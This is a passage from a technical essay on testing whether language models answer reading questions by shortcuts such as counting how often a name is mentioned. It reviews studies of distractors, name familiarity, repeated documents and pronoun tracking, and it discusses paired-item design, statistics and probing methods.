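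A late mention can influence a model more than an early one. *Sorting through the noise* (2021) tested models on sentences such as "Sebastian lives in France, and Rowan lives in Indonesia". A similar fact about another person greatly lowered accuracy, but only when it came after the person in question. The sentences about Lopez should therefore come before the evidence in some items and after it in others.

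The control sentences should also have the same form as the sentences about Lopez. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compared several kinds of distracting text while keeping the prompt at about 20,000 tokens. Distractors in the same format as the right record did more harm than any other kind, including those with nearly the same name.

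### Familiar names

A model may also treat Lopez and Cho differently because one name is more common in its training text. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo2-32B whether pairs of people were married, using pairs in which one name occurs at least 100,000 times in a large training corpus and the other at most 1,000 times. The model answered yes to 70.9% of the questions when the common name came first, but to only 45.0% of the same questions when the rare name came first. If both names were common, the order made no significant difference.

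All of these couples were married, so putting the common name first may only have made the model more likely to say yes, not better at recognising the facts. Either way, its answer depended on whether the common name came first, although the question is logically the same in both orders. The model had no passage to read, and the effect could be weaker when a text states the answer.

Models are not always more likely to choose a wrong answer when its name is more familiar. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes questions in which models chose between a right and a wrong scientist. Every model tested made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was more famous. One GPT model had an error rate of 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others.

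The direction of the effect is hard to predict, so experimenters cannot just subtract it. They can use each pair of names twice, with the roles exchanged, so that Cho is the founder in half the items. Invented names are another option, and they also stop a model from answering from memory. This is a risk with famous people. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* that models relied more on memory and less on the supplied documents when a question was about a well-known entity.

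Since each item appears in several versions, the analysis can compare them item by item. Let b be the number of items on which the model switches to Lopez after the sentences about her but not after the control sentences, and c the number on which it does the reverse. McNemar's test, which He and colleagues used to compare their two word orders, gives

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

If b is 40 and c is 15, χ² is 625/55, or about 11.4. Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level.

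### The closest published tests use pronouns

No published test of current models seems to vary only how often a single passage mentions a named entity. The closest one, in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024), repeats another person's pronoun. Each short text introduces someone with a pronoun, such as an accountant and "her stomach". Up to five sentences then follow about a second person with a different pronoun, such as a taxpayer and "their day". The last sentence returns to the accountant and leaves a blank for the pronoun. People filled it in correctly 99.8% of the time.

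Adding one sentence about a second person lowered the models' accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Frequency cannot explain this drop, because each pronoun has appeared once at that point. The wrong pronoun appeared more recently, which may have misled the models.

As more sentences were added, models that predict the next word, such as Llama 2, got steadily worse. With five added sentences, the largest Llama 2 model was right 37% of the time, compared with 25% for choosing at random among the four possible pronouns. BERT-type models did worst with one added sentence and then partly recovered, whereas counting mentions would have made them worse as sentences were added. One of them, MosaicBERT, still scored 87% with five added sentences.

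The errors of the next-word models fit counting better. The share of errors in which the model repeated the second person's pronoun rose with the number of added sentences, to just under 85%. But each added sentence also moved the right pronoun further from the blank, and Gautam and colleagues had no version with neutral sentences of the same length. The right pronoun also always came first, so a model could answer every item correctly by returning the first pronoun in the text.

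*GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) repeated the test in German with newer models. For Llama-3.3-70B, the share of errors that repeated the second person's pronoun rose from 72% with one added sentence to 84% with five, but for all four BERT-type models it was lower with five added sentences than with two. The German test has the same problem with distance. Neither study included models trained to reason before answering, although Gautam and colleagues prompted some older chat models to reason step by step and found the same decline.

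### When documents disagree

Researchers have done much more work on answers repeated across documents. Many current systems search for documents and pass them to a language model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When the documents contradict each other, the number supporting each answer can be real evidence of which is correct.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each document, independently of the others, is right 70% of the time. If two documents say Lopez and one says Cho, the probability that Lopez is right is

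0.7² × 0.3 / (0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7) = 0.7.

*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) reports that human annotators also often went with the majority when sources disagreed. But if one of the documents that give Lopez as the answer is a copy of the other, it adds no evidence, and the probability falls to 0.5. The count matters even less in the clinic passage, which mentions Lopez often but never as head of the clinic after 2003.

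Jin and colleagues gave LLaMA2 7B between 5 and 20 documents per question and varied the ratio of truthful to misleading ones from 2:0 to 0:2. The model tended to give the answer that more documents supported. In a separate test with equal numbers of truthful and misleading documents, its responses contained 42.6% of the right answer's words, compared with 61.9% with no misleading documents. For ChatGPT, the share fell from 72.0% to 61.1%.

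These results do not separate agreement between sources from repetition of text. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) does, using 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained tables that disagreed on one detail about a fictional entity, such as a person's nationality. One value came from a government agency and the other from a social media user. Schuster and colleagues then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how much the models' probabilities changed.

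| Support for the social media value | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |

Repeating one user's table had nearly 90% of the effect of adding a second user's table, while naming a second user without repeating the table had little effect. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text. An instruction to ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Fine-tuning worked better, and in one comparison it cut the effect of repetition on a small Gemma model from 45.9 to 9.6 points.

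This is good evidence that repetition alone can sway a model, but those prompts didn't show which value was right. A model that uses repetition to break a tie may ignore it when the text gives a clear answer. The models also had to choose between two options without writing out any reasoning.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to controversial yes-or-no questions. The models changed their answers on 63% to 68% of the questions when the documents were independent, and on 70% to 77% when they were paraphrases of a single document.

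Naphade concludes that repetition can persuade a model more than independent support does. Part of this difference may arise because the dataset has fewer than five documents per side for the average question, while GPT-4o could write as many paraphrases as the experiment needed. Results for Llama-3.1-70B fit this explanation, since different documents worked better when there were only one or two, and paraphrases worked better when there were more.

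Paraphrases had less influence when the prompt already contained one document on each side. In that setting, Llama-3.1-70B responded more to different documents than to paraphrases, though some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases. If opposing evidence weakens the effect of repetition, a passage that states the answer outright may weaken it further, but Naphade did not test this.

### Do current models need the shortcut?

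A model that can follow who did what in a text has less need to count names. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, tested this with short stories in which somebody tidies a room and moves objects between containers. The question is where one object ends up.

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both released in 2024, answered nearly every question correctly at all five levels of difficulty. When people had to write the answer themselves, their accuracy fell from 87.2% with one object to 65.0% with three. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, who had at most 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer.

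Some of Drożdż and Heilbron's stories happen to test mention counts. In one, Sophia puts a key into a basket, where she notices a photo. She then moves the key from the basket to a box and the photo from the basket to a bag. The key ends up in the box, which the story mentions once, while it mentions the basket three times. In all three of their sample recall stories at the second and third levels, the most-mentioned container is the wrong answer. A model that followed the frequency rule would fail on these stories, so neither of the two large models can have relied on it.

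Familiar words do not explain the high scores either. When Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words such as "pothlard", or with unlikely ones such as "volcano", accuracy changed by no more than three points. This also suggests that invented names alone would not make a test of mention counts too hard.

The models may have used another shortcut. For example, they could have found the last sentence that mentions the object and returned the last container in it. This rule correctly answers all 11 sample recall questions, including the one about Sophia's key. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that their test cannot identify the method a model uses, and that the stories are short.

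A model that can track objects can still be distracted in other tasks. Llama 3.3 70B did very well on these stories, but when it made mistakes in German, it mostly repeated the second person's pronoun.

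## What a passed or failed pair leaves undecided

A model that fails a pair may have followed the entity-frequency rule, followed another rule that picks the same person, or not understood the words that changed. A pass is also ambiguous, because a different shortcut can answer both items correctly.

### Which shortcut did the model use?

In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) edited 100 Quoref passages to make pairs that they argue the frequency rule cannot pass. In their example, a man named Górecki mentions his aunt in Auschwitz, and the question asks for the last name of the person who had an aunt there. The edited passage introduces Górecki's nephew, Mike Wazowski, as the one who had the aunt.

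On the edited passages, RoBERTa-large fell from 92.0 to 70.7 F1, and BERT-base from 82.5 to 39.2. These drops fit the frequency shortcut, but in the printed example Górecki is also the first person named and the main subject, so at least three rules would give his name both times. F1 scores also don't show which wrong names the models chose.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested whether simple rules could explain how the models answer Quoref questions. Each rule chose one sentence, either the first or the one most similar to the question, and returned a name of the right type from it. The best rule got 21.5 F1, while the smallest model got 50.9. None of the rules counted mentions, so this comparison doesn't test whether the models use the frequency shortcut.

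A better test would use passages in which the rules disagree. Such passages should exist, because frequency and position overlap only partly. *Leveraging Contextual Information for Effective Entity Salience Detection* (2023) compares ways of finding the main entities in New York Times articles. Counting mentions gets an F1 of 53.6, while a classifier that also uses the position of the first mention gets 60.3, and position would add nothing if the two cues always agreed.

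Researchers can also write their own passages. Suppose a passage about a clinic names four people, most often Lopez, who headed the clinic until 2003. The key sentence is "In 2003 the board picked Cho to replace Lopez" in one item and "In 2003 the board picked Cho to assist Lopez" in the other. The question is again "Who headed the clinic after 2003?"

| Version | Named most often | Named first | Named in the title | Nearest to "2003" | Right answer with "replace" | Right answer with "assist" |
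|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lopez | Reyes | Haddad | Cho | Cho | Lopez |
| 2 | Haddad | Lopez | Reyes | Cho | Cho | Haddad |
| 3 | Reyes | Haddad | Lopez | Cho | Cho | Reyes |

Each rule gives the same name for both items, so none of them can pass a pair. The four rules give four different names, so a wrong answer points to a particular rule. Rotating the names controls for how familiar each one is. The design still can't distinguish choosing the most-mentioned person from choosing the last one named, because they are the same person. A closing sentence about a fifth person would fix that.

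Even with this design, a model may turn out to use more than one shortcut. Shinoda and colleagues found that their models had learned a mixture of shortcuts, so it makes more sense to report how often a model's wrong answers match each rule than to assign the model one rule.

### Did the model understand the edit?

A reader who did not know the word "almost" would fail many of Schlegel and colleagues' football pairs even without using a shortcut. Their DICE score partly addresses this by counting only cases in which the model got both the original and the control right.

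But a model can meet this condition without understanding the inserted word. The models averaged 14% on adverbs such as "almost" and 26% on the easiest kind of change. A rule that ignored all inserted words would do equally badly on every kind, so some of the failures probably come from misunderstanding particular words. Researchers could add a control that tests each word in a short example ("Lopez almost resigned. Did she resign?"), then drop the pairs that depend on a word the model gets wrong.

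The DICE condition can also leave very few items. BiDAF trained on DROP scored 18%, plus or minus 12 points, and a margin that wide implies that only about 40 of the 4,200 items met the condition. The control is also one sentence shorter than the other versions. A BERT model trained on the football reports got 81% of the originals and 79% of the changed reports right, but only 76% of the controls, and Schlegel and colleagues suspect that the missing sentence caused the drop.

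RoBERTa-large scored 92.0 F1 on the 100 original items in the Quoref pairs but 82.1 on Quoref's whole validation set, so the originals were easier than average. Its score of 70.7 on the edited items is 21 points below its score on the originals but only 11 below its score on the validation set. Part of the 21-point drop may be because the edited items are closer to ordinary difficulty.

### What a pass rules out

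Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A contrast set can show that a model lacks a skill but cannot confirm that the model has it, because nobody can write every possible variation of an item.

In another experiment, Ray Choudhury and colleagues paired questions such as "Which film came out earlier?" with versions that asked which came out later. Both versions named the two films. RoBERTa-large scored 99.4 F1 on the originals and 98.9 on the reversed questions, and BERT-base scored 98.4 and 91.8, so both models passed by the usual standard. But when the reversed questions used comparison words that were not in the training data, RoBERTa-large fell to 77.2 and BERT-base to 58.1. Guessing between two films would be right about half the time, so BERT-base had learned little about comparison beyond a few familiar words.

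A model can also pass by using a shortcut that the pair was not designed to catch. In the printed Górecki example, the name nearest to "aunt" is Górecki in the original passage and Wazowski in the edited one, so a model that picked the nearest name could answer both correctly.

Training on similar pairs makes a pass even less informative, because a model can learn to skip every sentence with a word like "almost". Schlegel and colleagues found that training on 500 to 1,000 changed football reports was usually enough to raise DICE above 80%, even on question types missing from those reports.

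### Cues that come from the editing

If every added "almost" changes the right answer, the word becomes a cue. *Competency Problems* (2021) analyses mathematically when small edits remove such cues. The only practical solution it finds is for edits to each feature to change the right answer half the time. For "almost", half the edits would change the answer, as in "almost scored", and half would leave it the same, as in "scored from almost 25 metres". The proof assumes that edits change each feature independently, which the paper describes as unrealistic for people's edits to language.

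Generated passages can contain their own cues to the answer. Schlegel and colleagues trained BERT on football reports with every word hidden except the possible answers. It got 29% of the original items right, compared with 6% for random choice, so the arrangement of names and numbers carried some information about the answer. But it got only 5% of the changed items right, so this cue could hardly help a model pass a pair.

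Schlegel and colleagues also compared their generated reports with human-written reports of American football games.

| Measure | Generated | Human-written | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of neighbouring sentences | 0.58 | 0.67 | Higher |
| Share of words that are distinct | 0.72 | 0.66 | Lower |
| Verbs shared by neighbouring sentences | 0.17 | 0.24 | Lower |
| Pronouns per noun | 0.07 | 0.05 | Lower |
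| Words shared between reports | 0.22 | 0.16 | Lower |

The first four measures correlate with human ratings of writing quality in essays. The human-written reports score only slightly better on four of the five measures, and Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the generated text is good enough for this kind of test. Their conclusion seems reasonable for vocabulary and flow, but none of the measures would detect a cue such as "almost".

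Edits written by language models may not make a test harder. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) reports that models often scored higher on contrast sets written by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini than on the original test items, which suggests the edited items were too easy.

Unusual wording may be less of a problem. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested whether language models prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Replacing common words with very rare ones made the sentences much less probable to the models but lowered their accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 points across seven base models. The losses were larger when the contrast depended on a noun's gender, which also matters for linking pronouns to people. They did not change proper names, so the study doesn't show whether invented names are safe.

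### Two audits of existing test items

Two studies from 2026 looked for cues of this kind in other tasks. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its current version has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. A simple classifier, given only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and number of negations, and not the question, identified true and false answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

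Negation was the most useful feature, and removing the count of negations lowered accuracy to 62.5%. The cue is partly legitimate, since the right reply to a misconception is often "No". But models trained on these answers can learn the cue instead of the facts. Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new questions on which the surface cues point to the false answer. A classifier built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 got 26.7% of these right after training on all of TruthfulQA, and 45.0% after training on a cleaned set of 476 questions. Results on 131 naturally written questions did not differ significantly.

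On the cleaned set, the six features give 52.2% accuracy. Like the filter for Who-did-What, the cleaning removes only the listed cues. The same kind of audit would be useful for paired passages. If a classifier can identify the edited item in a pair from length or negation alone, and the edited items usually have the less frequent entity as their answer, a model could use those cues to choose its answer.

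In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) studied fact-checking, where a model must decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Dataset makers have to construct the insufficient evidence. Three BERT-type models, each trained five times with a fixed "no evidence" marker, got a perfect F1 on items with the same marker, but zero when the evidence was related to the claim and still insufficient.

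The marker was deliberately crude, but models also struggled with more realistic constructions. Models trained with unrelated passages as the insufficient evidence recognised that evidence was insufficient in only 21.6% of 54 difficult items that people had checked. The checking was important because 10.8% of 250 candidate items were ambiguous, invalid or wrongly labelled.

Qiu and colleagues also paired 114 claims with both sufficient and insufficient evidence. Models were less confident in the original label when the evidence was insufficient. But the two passages could differ in length, style and detail, so this doesn't prove that the missing evidence lowered the models' confidence. Pairs that change only a word or two largely avoid this problem.

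### Errors in counting mentions

A pair can test the frequency rule only if the experimenter knows which entity is the most frequent. Suppose a passage says "Maria Lopez" once, "Lopez" twice, "she" (meaning Lopez) three times and "Cho" three times. A program that counts each form of a name separately makes Cho the most frequent person. Merging the forms gives a tie, and also counting pronouns puts Lopez ahead six to three.

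Programs that find main entities differ in how they count mentions. *SWAT* (2018) keeps two counts, one of the mentions its name finder recognises and one that also includes other expressions for the same entity. *Scalable Detection of Salient Entities in News Articles* (2024) notes that mistakes in linking such expressions make its counts too low. The undercount can be larger for a person usually referred to as "she" or "the founder" than for someone always referred to by name.

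Random errors in counting entity mentions make a shortcut look weaker. Suppose the true difference in a model's accuracy between questions whose answer is the most frequent entity and the rest is 10 points. If 15% of the questions in each group belong in the other, the measured difference is 10 × (1 − 2 × 0.15) = 7 points. For a test of a few hundred pairs, it is best to count by hand and use passages where one entity is clearly the most frequent, whether or not pronouns are counted.

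### How much can 100 pairs show?

If a model passes a share p of n pairs, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If a model passes 70 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its pass rate is about 61% to 79%. Narrowing the margin from 9 points to 5 would take about 323 pairs. The uncertainty is larger if many pairs come from the same passage or template, because the model may pass or fail them together.

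Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise, since only the pairs on which they disagree matter. If one model passes 70 and the other 60, the difference is significant under McNemar's test only if they disagree on 26 pairs or fewer. The large drops in the Quoref experiment far exceed these margins, but the difference between BERT-base (39.2 F1 on edited items) and the smaller BERT-medium (35.8) does not.

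The formula doesn't work when a model passes every pair, because it gives a margin of error of zero. For n passed pairs, an exact method gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/n) on the failure rate, which is 3.6% for 100 pairs. Qiu and colleagues used the same method for a model that recognised none of the 54 difficult items, and got an upper limit of 6.6% on its success rate.

### Which words does the model rely on?

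Ray Choudhury and colleagues also tried to examine how the models reached their answers. They first defined a competent reader as one who interprets the question, finds the relevant part of the passage, and then works out whom an expression refers to or compares two values. For Quoref, the words a model should rely on are the names, pronouns and other expressions that refer to the answer. They compared these with the other words in the passage, excluding any that also occur in the question.

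They measured each word's importance in two ways. Occlusion replaces the word with a blank marker and records how much the score for the start of the answer changes. Integrated Gradients starts from a fully blanked-out text and moves gradually towards the real text, adding up how sensitive the score is to each word along the way.

The table covers only pairs where the model answered both items correctly. It gives the share of those pairs in which the relevant words were significantly more important than the others.

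| Model | F1 on edited items | Integrated Gradients (%) | Occlusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 70.7 | 33.3 | 69.7 |
| BERT-large | 50.8 | 12.5 | 58.3 |
| BERT-base | 39.2 | 21.4 | 42.9 |
| BERT-medium | 35.8 | 81.8 | 36.4 |
| BERT-small | 29.4 | 83.3 | 33.3 |

According to Integrated Gradients, the smallest models rely most on the right words, but according to Occlusion, the largest do. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients may not reflect how the models work, or that relying more on these words may not help. Occlusion agrees better with the test scores, but that is a weak reason to trust it, since the methods were used to get evidence independent of those scores. The samples are also small, as BERT-small can have answered at most 29 of the 100 pairs correctly.

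Technical choices also affect the results. Integrated Gradients gives a list of numbers for each word, which the researchers had to reduce to one. They tested three ways of doing this on randomly chosen groups of words, which should differ significantly in about 5% of cases. With the method they chose, the groups differed significantly in 5.2% to 7.3% of cases, compared with 11.3% to 28.9% for the other two. However, the chosen method ignores whether a word counts for or against the answer.

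Knowing which words a model relies on may not reveal the frequency shortcut. If the answer is Lopez, a careful reader should use the mentions of Lopez, but a model that counts mentions uses them too. Occlusion could also miss the counting. If a passage names Lopez six times, hiding one mention leaves five, which may still be the highest count, so no single mention looks important. An experimenter would have to hide several mentions at once and check when the answer changes.

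### Probing what a model represents

Another approach is to test whether a model's internal vectors contain the information that careful reading requires. In *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021) used a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from BERT's vectors for two expressions whether the expressions refer to the same thing. If the probe does well, the vectors presumably contain that information.

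The probe scored 81.2 both before and after BERT was trained to answer questions on SQuAD. When the training answers were replaced with random phrases, BERT's question-answering score fell from 81.9 to 7.4 F1, but the probe still scored 78.9.

The contrast was just as large on Quoref. A fully trained model got 69.5 F1 and one with frozen BERT layers got 10.2, but their probe scores were 83.1 and 81.7. The gap in question answering remained after the researchers removed questions that a simple rule could solve or that a model could still answer with the pronouns scrambled, although the trained model's F1 fell to 38.4.

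The probe's own test data had shortcuts. A method that memorised the training examples and guessed on the rest, without using BERT, scored 78.1. About 78% of the test examples are pairs of expressions that do not refer to the same thing, so always answering "no" would score about the same.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues found that the best trained model improved the probe's accuracy by 13.3 points on examples where the right answer is "yes", compared with 1.9 points overall. They take the larger gain as evidence that training on suitable questions improves what BERT represents about coreference. But accuracy on the "no" examples fell by 1.2 points, so part of the gain on "yes" examples may come from the probe answering "yes" more often, which makes the overall gain the safer estimate.

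Even a perfect probe score would show only that the model encodes whom "she" refers to, not that it uses this information to answer questions. Such a score would not rule out the frequency shortcut either, because a model that counts "she" as a mention of Lopez also needs that information.
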